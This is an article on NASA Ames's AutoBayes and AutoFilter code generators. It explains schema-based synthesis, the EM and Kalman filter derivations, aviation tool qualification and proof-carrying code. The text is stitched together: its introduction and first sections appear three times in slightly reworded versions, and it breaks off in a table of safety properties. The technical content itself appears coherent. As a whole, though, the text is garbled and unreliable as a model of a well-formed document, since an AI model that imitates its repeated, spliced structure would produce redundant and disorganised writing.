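# AutoBayes and AutoFilter: NASA Ames program generators whose code comes with safety proofs

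## What AutoBayes and AutoFilter do, and how they write code

AutoBayes and AutoFilter are code generators, programs that write other programs. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center began work on AutoBayes in the late 1990s and on AutoFilter a few years later. The user writes a specification, a short mathematical description of a problem, and the system turns it into C or C++ code that solves the problem. AutoBayes generates code for statistical data analysis, and AutoFilter generates Kalman filters, the algorithms that spacecraft, aircraft and rovers use to estimate their position, attitude and speed from noisy sensor readings. Both systems later gained an extension that writes logical annotations along with each program. A theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) can use these annotations to show that the code will never perform certain unsafe operations, such as reading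 outside an array.

### People, uses and present state

In 1999 Buntine, Fischer and Pressburger described a first version in *Towards Automated Synthesis of Data Mining Programs*. It was 9,000 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, and turned a statistical model into pseudo-code, an outline that still had to be translated into a real programming language. They built it because analysts like to try one statistical model after another, and writing a new program for each one takes too much work.

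Johann Schumann then joined the project, and *AutoBayes* (Fischer and Schumann, 2003) gave the fullest account of how the system works. By then the system had about 31,000 lines of Prolog and wrote code that plugs into Matlab and Octave, two environments for numerical computing. AutoFilter followed an earlier Ames system, Amphion/NAV, which derived navigation software by pure logical deduction. Amphion/NAV ran into trouble with larger problems, so Jon Whittle and Schumann built AutoFilter on the core of AutoBayes instead. *Automating the Implementation of Kalman Filter Algorithms* (Whittle and Schumann, 2004) presented AutoFilter with an example from deep-space navigation.

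AutoBayes has been used to analyze Hubble Space Telescope images of planetary nebulae, the shells of gas that dying stars throw off. Kevin Knuth and Arsen Hajian had already written Matlab code that fits models to an image of the nebula IC 418. In 2003 they joined the AutoBayes team to repeat the analysis. Fischer, Hajian and colleagues reported in *Automatic Derivation of Statistical Data Analysis Algorithms* that the generated programs gave the same results. For the simplest model, a blurred round blob, the generated C++ converged in 11 seconds, compared with 174 for the Matlab. Part of the speedup came from the C++ being compiled while the Matlab was interpreted. A more detailed model exhausted the available memory until the team switched off the symbolic solver.

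Schumann, Jafari and colleagues (2008), in *AutoBayes Program Synthesis System Users Manual*, list further uses at NASA, including work with simulations of abort and re-entry for the Orion spacecraft and with radar data from more than 10,000 aircraft climbs. The manual offers the source as an archive file and mentions a repository that only machines inside Ames could reach. The Astrophysics Source Code Library added an *AutoBayes* entry to its public catalogue in 2019, but the entry gives no release date and shows no sign of maintenance. There does not seem to be a public repository of the code today. Both generators are best thought of as research systems of the 2000s.

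### From a specification to a program

Fischer and Schumann explain the method using a mixture of Gaussians. Suppose an instrument has measured 2,400 energies, each from one of three classes of molecule. The measurements in class j follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and the class makes up a proportion φⱼ of the whole. Nobody knows which measurement belongs to which class. The task is to find the proportions, means and standard deviations that make the observed data most probable.

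The specification for this takes fewer than 20 lines. Most of them declare variables and constraints, for instance that the proportions add up to one. Two lines carry the substance. The first describes the data:

`x(I) ~ gauss(mu(c(I)), sigma(c(I)))`

In words, measurement number I follows a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are those of its class, c(I). The second line sets the goal:

`max pr(x | {phi, mu, sigma}) wrt {phi, mu, sigma}`

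Neither line mentions an algorithm, a loop or an order of steps. AutoBayes has to supply all of that.

It begins by building a Bayesian network, a graph with one node per variable and an arrow wherever one variable's distribution depends on another. Here an arrow runs from φ to c, because the proportions determine how likely each class is, and arrows run from c, μ and σ to x. The program can then check whether variables are statistically independent by following arrows, which takes far less computation than manipulating probabilities.

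AutoBayes then searches through its schemas, which are code templates with conditions that determine when each may be used and how its gaps are filled. *Certification Support for Automatically Generated Programs* (Schumann, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) includes a simple schema for finding the maximum of a function that has a first derivative. If AutoBayes can solve the equation "derivative equals zero" symbolically, the schema produces a single assignment. If not, it produces a loop that climbs towards the maximum, with gaps for the starting value, the step length and the direction. AutoBayes fills each gap by looking for another schema.

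AutoBayes tries its schemas in a fixed order. When one fits, it moves on to the subproblems in that schema's gaps. When none fits, it backtracks to the last point where it had a choice and takes the next option. Backtracking also produces alternative programs for one specification. For the simple nebula model, Fischer and colleagues let the search run to the end and got 224 programs in 35 minutes, many of them identical.

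On the mixture problem, AutoBayes first tries to break the goal into independent pieces. The schema for this encodes a theorem about Bayesian networks, and one of its conditions is that every variable with an arrow into x must be among the known quantities in the goal. The class variable c has an arrow into x but is not among them, so the schema fails. AutoBayes then tries a schema for problems with a hidden variable, in this case c. This schema contains the skeleton of a standard algorithm, expectation maximization (EM).

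EM works with a table q, in which qᵢⱼ is the probability that measurement i belongs to class j. The table starts out as a random guess. The program then alternates between two steps until the numbers barely change:

- The M-step takes the table as given and computes the most likely φ, μ and σ.
- The E-step takes those values as given and recomputes the table.

The schema leaves the contents of both steps open. For the M-step, AutoBayes's new goal is to maximize the joint probability of c and x. The decomposition schema that failed before now applies because c has moved to the other side of the goal. It splits the problem into finding φ from the class assignments and finding μ and σ from the measurements.

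What remains is calculus, and AutoBayes does it symbolically. In the manual, Schumann and colleagues reproduce the derivation that the system writes out for this very example. It replaces the probability of each measurement by the formula for a Gaussian and takes the logarithm, which turns a product into a sum without moving the maximum. Because the true classes are unknown, it averages over them with the weights in q. The result is the weighted log-likelihood:

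L = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ [ −log σⱼ − ½ log 2π − (xᵢ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²) ]

No term mixes two classes, so AutoBayes can treat each class j on its own, and the term with 2π is a constant that it can drop. Setting the derivative with respect to μⱼ to zero gives

Σᵢ qᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ) / σⱼ² = 0, and therefore μⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ xᵢ / Σᵢ qᵢⱼ

The new mean is the average of the data, with each point weighted by the probability that it belongs to the class. For example, if the points 1, 2 and 9 have weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.9 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 3.4, the weights add up to 1.8, and the new mean is 3.4 / 1.8, or about 1.89. The unweighted average would be 4. The new mean is lower because the point at 9 probably belongs to another class and so has little weight.

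The derivative with respect to σⱼ leads in the same way to

σⱼ² = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ)² / Σᵢ qᵢⱼ

For the three points, this gives a variance of about 3.21 and a standard deviation, its square root, of about 1.79. The proportions have to add up to one, so finding them calls for a Lagrange multiplier (the textbook method for maximizing under a constraint). The resulting proportion is the average weight, 1.8 / 3 = 0.6.

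Each of these formulas is a closed-form solution, an explicit expression that needs no trial and error, so it becomes a short loop in the final program. The formula for a class's mean divides by zero if all the class's weights are zero, so AutoBayes inserts a test for that case. It also adds tests for other assumptions it could not prove, provided that checking them while the program runs takes little computation.

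Fischer and Schumann report that AutoBayes generated 389 lines of C++, including comments, for the whole example in about 12 seconds on a workstation of the time. The generated program needed 1,163 rounds of the EM loop on the 2,400 artificial measurements.

I think most programmers would agree that two smaller problems in the same paper are a better argument for code generation than the line counts.

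## What AutoBayes and AutoFilter do, and how they write code

AutoBayes and AutoFilter are code generators, programs that write other programs. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center began work on AutoBayes in the late 1990s and on AutoFilter a few years later. The user writes a specification, a short mathematical description of a problem, and the system turns it into C or C++ code that solves it. AutoBayes generates code for statistical data analysis, and AutoFilter generates code for Kalman filters, the algorithms that spacecraft, aircraft and rovers use to estimate their position, attitude and speed from noisy sensor readings. Both systems later gained an extension that writes logical annotations along with each program. A theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) can use these annotations to show that the code will never do certain dangerous things, such as reading outside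 an array.

### People, uses and present state

In 1999, Buntine, Fischer and Pressburger described a first version of AutoBayes in *Towards Automated Synthesis of Data Mining Programs*. It consisted of 9,000 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, and turned a statistical model into pseudo-code, which still had to be translated into a real programming language. They built it because analysts like to try one statistical model after another, and writing a new program for each takes too much work.

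Johann Schumann then joined the project. Fischer and Schumann's *AutoBayes* (2003) describes in detail how the system works. Their version had about 31,000 lines of Prolog and wrote code that plugs into Matlab and Octave, two environments for numerical computing.

In one well-documented use, AutoBayes generated programs to analyze Hubble Space Telescope images of planetary nebulae, the shells of gas that dying stars throw off. Kevin Knuth and Arsen Hajian had already used Matlab code to fit a series of models to an image of the nebula IC 418. Both then worked with the AutoBayes team to repeat the analysis, and in 2003 Fischer, Hajian and colleagues reported in *Automatic Derivation of Statistical Data Analysis Algorithms* that the generated programs gave the same results. For the simplest model, a blurred round blob, the generated C++ converged in 11 seconds, compared with 174 for the Matlab.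 The C++ was compiled and the Matlab was interpreted, so the generator probably accounts for only part of the speedup. A more detailed model used up the available memory until the team switched off the symbolic solver.

Fischer and colleagues recount that an earlier system, Amphion/NAV, derived navigation software by pure logical deduction but ran into trouble with larger problems. This led to AutoFilter, which instead reuses the core of AutoBayes and has its own specification language. Whittle and Schumann (2004) presented AutoFilter in *Automating the Implementation of Kalman Filter Algorithms*, with an example from deep-space navigation.

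Schumann, Jafari and colleagues (2008), in *AutoBayes Program Synthesis System Users Manual*, list further uses of AutoBayes at NASA, including work with simulations of abort and re-entry for the Orion spacecraft and data from more than 10,000 aircraft climbs. According to the manual, the source was available as an archive file and in a repository that only machines inside Ames could reach. The Astrophysics Source Code Library added an *AutoBayes* entry to its public catalogue in 2019, but the entry has no release date or sign of maintenance. The code does not seem to have a public repository today, so it is safest to treat both generators as research systems of the 2000s.

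### From a specification to a program

Fischer and Schumann explain the method with a problem called a mixture of Gaussians. Suppose an instrument has measured 2,400 energies, each from one of three classes of molecule. The measurements in class j follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and they make up a proportion φⱼ of the total. Nobody knows which measurement belongs to which class. The task is to find the proportions, means and standard deviations that make the observed data most probable.

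The specification for this takes fewer than 20 lines. Most of them declare variables and constraints, for instance that the proportions add up to one. Two lines carry the substance. The first describes the data:

`x(I) ~ gauss(mu(c(I)), sigma(c(I)))`

In words, measurement number I follows a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are those of its class, c(I). The other line sets the goal:

`max pr(x | {phi, mu, sigma}) wrt {phi, mu, sigma}`

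Neither line mentions an algorithm, a loop or an order of steps. AutoBayes has to supply all of that.

It begins by building a Bayesian network, a graph with one node per variable and an arrow wherever one variable's distribution depends on another. Here an arrow runs from φ to c, because the proportions determine how likely each class is, and arrows run from c, μ and σ to x. The program can then check whether variables are statistically independent by following arrows, which takes far less computation than manipulating probabilities.

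AutoBayes then searches through its schemas, which are code templates with conditions on when they apply and rules for filling their gaps. *Certification Support for Automatically Generated Programs* (Schumann, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) gives a simple schema for finding the maximum of a function, which applies only if the function has a first derivative. If AutoBayes can solve the equation "derivative equals zero" symbolically, the schema produces a single assignment. Otherwise, it produces a loop that climbs towards the maximum, with gaps for the starting value, the step length and the direction. AutoBayes fills each gap by looking for another schema.

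AutoBayes tries its schemas in a fixed order. When one fits, it moves on to the subproblems in that schema's gaps. When none fits, it backtracks to the last point where it had a choice and takes the next option. Backtracking also lets it generate alternative programs for one specification. For the simple nebula model, Fischer and colleagues got 224 programs in 35 minutes, many of them identical.

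On the mixture problem, AutoBayes first tries to break the goal into independent pieces. The schema for this encodes a theorem about Bayesian networks, and it applies only if every variable with an arrow into x appears to the right of the bar in the goal. The class variable c has an arrow into x but does not appear there, so the schema fails. AutoBayes then tries a schema for problems with a hidden variable, in this case c. This schema contains the skeleton of a standard algorithm, expectation maximization (EM).

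EM works with a table q, in which qᵢⱼ is the probability that measurement i belongs to class j. The table starts out as a random guess. The program then alternates between two steps until the numbers barely change:

- The M-step holds the table fixed and computes the most likely φ, μ and σ.
- The E-step holds those values fixed and recomputes the table.

The schema doesn't specify how to carry out either step. In the M-step, the goal is to maximize the joint probability of c and x. Because c is now to the left of the bar with x, the decomposition schema that failed before applies. It splits the problem into finding φ from the class assignments and finding μ and σ from the measurements.

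What remains is calculus, and AutoBayes does it symbolically. The manual reproduces the derivation that the system writes out for this very example. AutoBayes replaces the probability of each measurement by the formula for a Gaussian and takes the logarithm, which turns a product into a sum without moving the maximum. Because the true classes are unknown, it averages over them with the weights in q. The result is the weighted log-likelihood:

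L = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ [ −log σⱼ − ½ log 2π − (xᵢ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²) ]

No term mixes two classes, so AutoBayes can treat each class j on its own, and the term with 2π is a constant that it can drop. Setting the derivative with respect to μⱼ to zero gives

Σᵢ qᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ) / σⱼ² = 0, and therefore μⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ xᵢ / Σᵢ qᵢⱼ

The new mean is the average of the data, with each point weighted by the probability that it belongs to the class. For example, if the points are 1, 2 and 9, with weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.9 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 3.4. The weights add up to 1.8, so the new mean is 3.4 / 1.8, or about 1.89. The unweighted average would be 4. The point at 9 affects the new mean less because it probably belongs to another class.

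The derivative with respect to σⱼ leads in the same way to

σⱼ² = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ)² / Σᵢ qᵢⱼ

For the three points, this gives a variance of about 3.21, whose square root, about 1.79, is the standard deviation. The proportions must add up to one, so finding them calls for a Lagrange multiplier (the textbook method for maximizing under a constraint). The result is the average weight, 1.8 / 3 = 0.6.

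All of these are closed-form solutions, meaning explicit formulas that need no trial and error, so each becomes a short loop in the generated program. The formula for the mean would divide by zero if all the weights of a class were zero, so AutoBayes inserts a test for that case. It also inserts tests for other assumptions it could not prove during the derivation, if checking them at run time takes little computation.

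For the whole example, Fischer and Schumann report that AutoBayes generated 389 lines of C++, including comments, in about 12 seconds on a workstation of the time. Two smaller problems in their paper show the value of code generation better than that line count. Each has a 17-line specification for estimating the mean and variance of a single Gaussian. They differ only in the prior on the mean, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the mean before seeing the data. If the spread of this prior depends on the variance of the data, a closed-form solution exists, and AutoBayes writes 126 lines. If the spread is a free number, no closed-form solution exists, and AutoBayes writes 478 lines around a numerical search. A programmer who had written the shorter version by hand would have had to start again to accommodate this small change in the prior.

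### AutoFilter and the Kalman filter

AutoFilter uses the same machinery on a different kind of problem. *Adding Assurance to Automatically Generated Code*, a 2004 paper by Denney, Fischer and Schumann, illustrates it with a very simple planetary rover. The rover's state x has three variables: the speed of its left wheels, the speed of its right wheels, and its yaw, the direction in which the chassis points. The specification contains two models. The process model gives the next state as a matrix F times the current state, plus random noise. The measurement model gives the sensor readings z as a matrix H times the state, plus noise. If the rover has speed sensors on its wheels and a gyro for the yaw, each sensor reads one state variable directly, so H is very simple.

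A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state and a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain the estimate is. It first predicts both from the process model, where Q is the covariance of the process noise:

x̂⁻ = F x̂ and P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

Then it updates the prediction with the new readings, where R is the covariance of the sensor noise:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (z − H x̂⁻) and P = (I − K H) P⁻

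The matrix K, the Kalman gain, sets how far the filter moves from its prediction towards the readings. With a single wheel, the matrices are single numbers. If the filter predicts a speed of 10 centimetres per second with variance 4, and a sensor with variance 1 reads 12, the gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6, and its variance falls to 0.8.

With several variables, P also holds the covariances between their errors. The covariance between the left wheel's error and the right wheel's is the same in either order, so P must be symmetric, meaning that the entry in row 1, column 2 must equal the entry in row 2, column 1. A programmer who forgets the transpose in F P Fᵀ will usually break this symmetry. The program would still run, but produce bad estimates.

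AutoFilter has one or more schemas for each block of these equations, according to *Rapid Exploration of the Design Space During Automatic Generation of Kalman Filter Code* (Richardson, Schumann and colleagues, 2005). One top-level schema prepares the model, for instance by replacing curved relationships with linear approximations, and then assembles the blocks. The savings are similar to those of AutoBayes. For example, adding gyro drift to a model changed 9 lines of the specification and 135 lines of the generated code. Richardson and colleagues also specified the attitude control filter of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe and replaced parts of the original code with generated code. The two versions gave essentially identical estimates in the probe's simulator.

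### Why anyone should trust the result

Flight software needs stronger evidence than agreement in a simulator. The traditional argument for systems like AutoBayes is that their output is "correct by construction". Fischer and Schumann describe each schema as an axiom stating that the template solves the problem if the conditions hold. The search for a program is then a search for a proof, so they call the generated code "provably correct".

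A proof still depends on its axioms being correct, though. The decomposition schemas rest on theorems, but the large statistical schemas such as EM follow less directly from theory. In the same paper, Fischer and Schumann write that some of these have been independently proved correct, while others are "just empirically validated".

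## What AutoBayes and AutoFilter do, and how they write code

AutoBayes and AutoFilter are code generators, programs that write other programs. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California began work on AutoBayes in the late 1990s and on AutoFilter a few years later. The user writes a specification, a short mathematical description of a problem, and the system turns it into C or C++ code that solves the problem. AutoBayes covers statistical data analysis, while AutoFilter covers Kalman filters, the algorithms that spacecraft, aircraft and rovers use to work out their position, attitude and speed from noisy sensor readings. Both systems later gained an extension that writes logical annotations along with each program. A theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) can use these annotations to show that the code will never do certain dangerous things, such as reading outside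 an array.

### People, uses and present state

In 1999, Buntine, Fischer and Pressburger described a first version of AutoBayes in *Towards Automated Synthesis of Data Mining Programs*. It consisted of 9,000 lines of the logic programming language Prolog and turned a statistical model into pseudo-code, an outline that still had to be translated into a real programming language. They built it because analysts like to try one statistical model after another, and writing a new program for each takes too much work.

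Johann Schumann then joined the project, and Fischer and Schumann's *AutoBayes* (2003) describes in detail how the system works. Their version had about 31,000 lines of Prolog and wrote code that plugs into Matlab and Octave, two environments for numerical computing.

One well-documented use of AutoBayes was to analyze Hubble Space Telescope images of planetary nebulae, the shells of gas that dying stars throw off. Kevin Knuth and Arsen Hajian had already fitted a series of models to an image of the nebula IC 418, and they then worked with the AutoBayes team to repeat the analysis. *Automatic Derivation of Statistical Data Analysis Algorithms* (Fischer, Hajian and colleagues, 2003) reports that the generated programs gave the same results as the scientists' own Matlab code. For the simplest model, a blurred round blob, the generated C++ converged in 11 seconds, compared with 174 for the Matlab.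 The generator probably accounts for only part of the speedup, because the C++ was compiled and the Matlab was interpreted. A more detailed model exhausted the available memory until the team switched off the symbolic solver.

AutoFilter grew out of difficulties with an earlier system, Amphion/NAV. According to Fischer and colleagues, Amphion/NAV derived navigation software by pure logical deduction and ran into trouble with larger problems. AutoFilter instead reuses the core of AutoBayes, with its own specification language. Whittle and Schumann (2004) presented it in *Automating the Implementation of Kalman Filter Algorithms* with an example from deep-space navigation.

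*AutoBayes Program Synthesis System Users Manual* (Schumann, Jafari and colleagues, 2008) lists further uses of AutoBayes at NASA, including work with simulations of abort and re-entry for the Orion spacecraft and with data from more than 10,000 aircraft climbs. The manual offers the source code as an archive file and mentions a repository that only machines inside Ames could reach. The Astrophysics Source Code Library added an *AutoBayes* entry to its public catalogue in 2019, but the entry shows no release date or sign of maintenance. The code does not seem to have a public repository today. It is safest to think of both generators as research systems of the 2000s.

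### From a specification to a program

Fischer and Schumann explain the method using a statistical problem called a mixture of Gaussians. Suppose an instrument has measured 2,400 energies, each from one of three classes of molecule, but nobody knows which measurement belongs to which class. The measurements in class j follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and the class makes up a proportion φⱼ of the whole. The task is to find the proportions, means and standard deviations that make the observed data most probable.

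The specification for this takes fewer than 20 lines. Most of them declare variables and constraints, for instance that the proportions add up to one. Two lines carry the substance. One describes the data:

`x(I) ~ gauss(mu(c(I)), sigma(c(I)))`

In words, measurement number I follows a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are those of its class, c(I). The other line sets the goal:

`max pr(x | {phi, mu, sigma}) wrt {phi, mu, sigma}`

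Neither line mentions an algorithm, a loop or an order of steps. AutoBayes has to supply all of that.

AutoBayes begins by building a Bayesian network, a graph with one node per variable and an arrow wherever one variable's distribution depends on another. Here an arrow runs from φ to c, because the proportions determine how likely each class is, and arrows run from c, μ and σ to x. The program can then check whether variables are statistically independent by following the arrows, which takes far less computation than manipulating probabilities.

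AutoBayes then searches through schemas, which are code templates with conditions on when they apply and rules for filling their gaps. *Certification Support for Automatically Generated Programs* (Schumann, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) includes a simple schema for finding the maximum of a function. It applies only if the function has a first derivative. If AutoBayes can solve symbolically for where the derivative equals zero, the schema produces a single assignment. Otherwise, it produces a loop that climbs towards the maximum, with gaps for the starting value, step length and direction. AutoBayes fills each gap by looking for another schema.

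AutoBayes tries its schemas in a fixed order until one fits, then moves on to the subproblems in that schema's gaps. If none fits, it backtracks to the last choice it made and takes the next option. Backtracking also produces alternative programs for one specification. For the simple nebula model, Fischer and colleagues got 224 programs in 35 minutes, many of them identical.

On the mixture problem, AutoBayes first tries to break the goal into independent pieces. The schema for this encodes a theorem about Bayesian networks, and it applies only if every variable with an arrow into x is to the right of the bar in the goal. The class variable c has an arrow into x but is not to the right of the bar, so the schema does not apply. AutoBayes then reaches a schema for problems with a hidden variable, such as c, which contains the skeleton of a standard algorithm called expectation maximization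 (EM).

EM works with a table q, in which qᵢⱼ is the probability that measurement i belongs to class j. The table starts out as a random guess. The program then alternates between two steps until the numbers barely change:

- The M-step holds the table fixed and computes the most likely φ, μ and σ.
- The E-step holds those values fixed and recomputes the table.

The schema does not specify what either step contains. In the M-step, the goal is to maximize the joint probability of c and x. Because c is now to the left of the bar with x, the decomposition schema that failed before applies. It splits the problem into finding φ from the class assignments and finding μ and σ from the measurements.

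What remains is calculus, and AutoBayes does it symbolically. The manual reproduces the derivation that the system writes out for this very example. AutoBayes replaces the probability of each measurement by the formula for a Gaussian and takes the logarithm, which turns a product into a sum without moving the maximum. Because the true classes are unknown, it averages over them with the weights in q. The result is the weighted log-likelihood:

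L = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ [ −log σⱼ − ½ log 2π − (xᵢ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²) ]

No term mixes two classes, so AutoBayes can treat each class j on its own, and the term with 2π is a constant that it can drop. Setting the derivative with respect to μⱼ to zero gives

Σᵢ qᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ) / σⱼ² = 0, and therefore μⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ xᵢ / Σᵢ qᵢⱼ

The new mean is the average of the data, with each point weighted by the probability that it belongs to the class. Take three points, 1, 2 and 9, with weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.9 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 3.4, the weights add up to 1.8, and the new mean is 3.4 / 1.8, or about 1.89. The plain average would be 4, which is higher because it gives full weight to the point at 9, even though that point probably belongs to another class.

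The derivative with respect to σⱼ leads in the same way to

σⱼ² = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ)² / Σᵢ qᵢⱼ

For the three points, this gives a variance of about 3.21 and a standard deviation of about 1.79, its square root. The proportions have to add up to one, so finding them requires a Lagrange multiplier (the textbook method for maximizing under a constraint). The resulting proportion is the average weight, 1.8 / 3 = 0.6.

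All of these are closed-form solutions, explicit expressions that need no trial and error, so each becomes a short loop in the final program. The derivation also shows that the formula for the mean divides by zero if all the weights of a class are zero, so AutoBayes inserts a test for that case. It also inserts tests for other assumptions it could not prove, provided that checking them takes little computation while the program runs.

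For the whole example, Fischer and Schumann report 389 lines of C++, including comments, which AutoBayes generated in about 12 seconds on a workstation of the time. Two smaller problems in their paper are better evidence for the value of code generation. Both involve estimating the mean and variance of a single Gaussian, and both have 17-line specifications. The specifications differ in one prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the mean before seeing the data. When the spread of this prior depends on the variance of the data, a closed-form solution exists and AutoBayes writes 126 lines. Changing the spread to a free number rules out a closed-form solution, so AutoBayes writes 478 lines around a numerical search. A programmer who had written the shorter version by hand would have had to start again to make this small change.

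### AutoFilter and the Kalman filter

AutoFilter uses the same machinery on a different kind of problem. *Adding Assurance to Automatically Generated Code* (Denney, Fischer and Schumann, 2004) illustrates it with a very simple planetary rover. The rover's state x consists of the speeds of its left and right wheels and its yaw, the direction in which the chassis points. The specification contains two models. The process model gives the next state as a matrix F times the current state plus random noise. The measurement model gives the sensor readings z as a matrix H times the state plus noise. If the rover has speed sensors on its wheels and a gyro for the yaw, each sensor reads one state variable directly, so H is very simple.

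A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state and a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain the estimate is. It first predicts both from the process model, where Q is the covariance of the process noise:

x̂⁻ = F x̂ and P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

Then it updates the prediction with the new readings, where R is the covariance of the sensor noise and I the identity matrix:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

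x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (z − H x̂⁻) and P = (I − K H) P⁻

The matrix K, the Kalman gain, sets how far the filter moves from its prediction towards the readings. With a single wheel, the matrices are single numbers. If the filter predicts a speed of 10 centimetres per second with variance 4, and a sensor with variance 1 reads 12, the gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6, and its variance falls to 0.8.

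With several variables, P also holds the covariances between their errors. The covariance of the left wheel's error with the right wheel's equals that of the right with the left, so P must be symmetric, meaning that the entry in row 1, column 2 equals the entry in row 2, column 1. A programmer who forgets the transpose in F P Fᵀ will usually break this symmetry, and the program may well keep running and produce bad estimates.

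*Rapid Exploration of the Design Space During Automatic Generation of Kalman Filter Code* (Richardson, Schumann and colleagues, 2005) explains that AutoFilter has one or more schemas for each block of these equations. One top-level schema prepares the model, for instance by replacing nonlinear equations with linear approximations, and then assembles the blocks. Small edits to a specification again lead to much larger changes in the code. Adding gyro drift to a model changed 9 lines of the specification and 135 lines of the generated code. The Ames group also wrote a specification for the attitude filter of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe and replaced parts of the original code with generated code. In the probe's simulator, the two versions gave essentially identical estimates.

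### Why anyone should trust the result

Flight software needs stronger evidence of correctness than agreement in a simulator. The traditional argument for systems like AutoBayes is that their output is "correct by construction". Fischer and Schumann describe each schema as an axiom stating that if the schema's conditions hold, its template solves the problem. The search for a program is then a proof search, and they call the generated code "provably correct".

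However, a proof is only as reliable as its axioms. The decomposition schemas rest on theorems about Bayesian networks. The large statistical schemas, such as EM, are less like theorems, and Fischer and Schumann concede in the same paper that some schemas of this kind may have no proof and are "just empirically validated". Even the small schema for finding a maximum looks for a derivative of zero, which also occurs at minima, and the printed version, which is slightly simplified, contains no test to tell them apart. Somebody has to make sure that the schema is applied only to functions for which this does not matter.

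In 2002 Whalen, Schumann and Fischer had already objected, in *Synthesizing Certified Code*, that users must in practice "trust" the schemas. The derivation shows that AutoBayes put the fragments together properly, but it does not cover the code inside them, so a coding error in a template can pass into every program that uses it. They also objected that the derivation amounts to one enormous proof, while regulators ask about specific safety properties, and the relevant part is hard to extract, if it is there at all.

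The 2003 paper appears to contain such an error. In the printed C++ for the mixture problem, the line that sets sigma computes the weighted average of the squared deviations but doesn't take the square root. For the three points above, it would store 3.21 instead of 1.79, and the E-step then squares that number again. The derivation in the 2008 manual does include the root. The listing is an excerpt, so the error may have been introduced while preparing the paper for print. An error like this doesn't crash the program, and a reader can easily miss it.

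Denney, Fischer and Schumann judged it infeasible to fully verify the AutoFilter generator itself because of its size, complexity and "dynamic nature". Denney and Fischer's *Certifiable Program Generation* puts AutoBayes and AutoFilter together at about 100,000 lines by 2005. The "dynamic nature" matters because a generator like this becomes useful by acquiring new schemas, and each addition would require revisiting the proof.

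Testing the generator was not an easy alternative either, because DO-178B, the aviation standard for airborne software at the time, required developers to test a generator to the same level of criticality as the code it writes. For a filter that steers an aircraft, the whole Prolog system would have to meet the industry's strictest requirements. The successor standard, DO-178C, has a more elaborate version of this rule. According to the testing company Rapita Systems, a tool needs formal qualification if it does part of the required work and nobody verifies its output. Code generators fall into the most demanding category because they could insert errors into the flight software.

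Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports that Thales qualified a code generator at the second-highest of the five levels. That tool turns an XML file into source code, which is probably a much more direct translation than what AutoBayes does, since AutoBayes has to search and solve equations. The Ames judgment of "not feasible" therefore applies to generators like AutoBayes and AutoFilter, not to all code generators.

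The rules also allow developers to verify a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. Frédéric Pothon, in a guide on the website of the toolmaker AdaCore, warns that this does not earn the same certification credit. However, it means the size of the generator no longer matters. The Ames group took this approach, leaving the generator unverified and setting out to prove that each program it wrote was safe.

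## How a program and its safety proof are produced together

Checking every program instead of the generator requires a new proof each time, one that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. The Ames group adapted a scheme for this that George Necula and Peter Lee had developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s.

### Proof-carrying code

Users sometimes want to run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Packet filters, which pick out the network packets that an application needs, are a typical case. They run much faster in the kernel, but a single stray write there can crash the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the kernel publish a set of safety rules. The supplier of a filter sends machine code with a proof that the code follows the rules, and the kernel checks the proof before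 running the code. Each filter was checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran at full speed.

The scheme, called proof-carrying code, works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The kernel derives the formula to be proved from the code, so an attacker can't substitute a valid proof of something else. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, points out that tampering with the code or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves a program that is still safe. The kernel's owner has to trust the safety rules, the component that derives the formula, and a proof checker whose core fits on a couple of pages.

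The supplier does the hard work. A proof about a loop needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass through it, and finding invariants automatically is very difficult in general. The packet filters had no loops, so they didn't need invariants. For larger programs, Necula hoped compilers would produce a proof along with the machine code.

The Ames group used AutoBayes and AutoFilter in place of such a compiler. The author of a schema knows what each of its loops is for, and so can write the invariant into the schema next to the code. Denney and Fischer describe other differences from Necula's scheme. They work on source code instead of machine code, which lets them state properties such as the symmetry of a matrix. They also use existing general-purpose theorem provers. Because they don't ship the proofs with the program, they call their generators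 "certifiable" and not "certifying". However, in their later *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification*, they count proof-carrying code as "certifiable" too.

### Safety properties and safety policies

A safety property is an exact statement of what a program must never do when it runs. Denney, Fischer and Schumann (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification*, cover five of them:

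| Property | Condition | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Array bounds | Every index lies between the array's lower and upper bounds | Any program |
| Initialization before use | Every variable and array element has a value before the program reads it | Any program |
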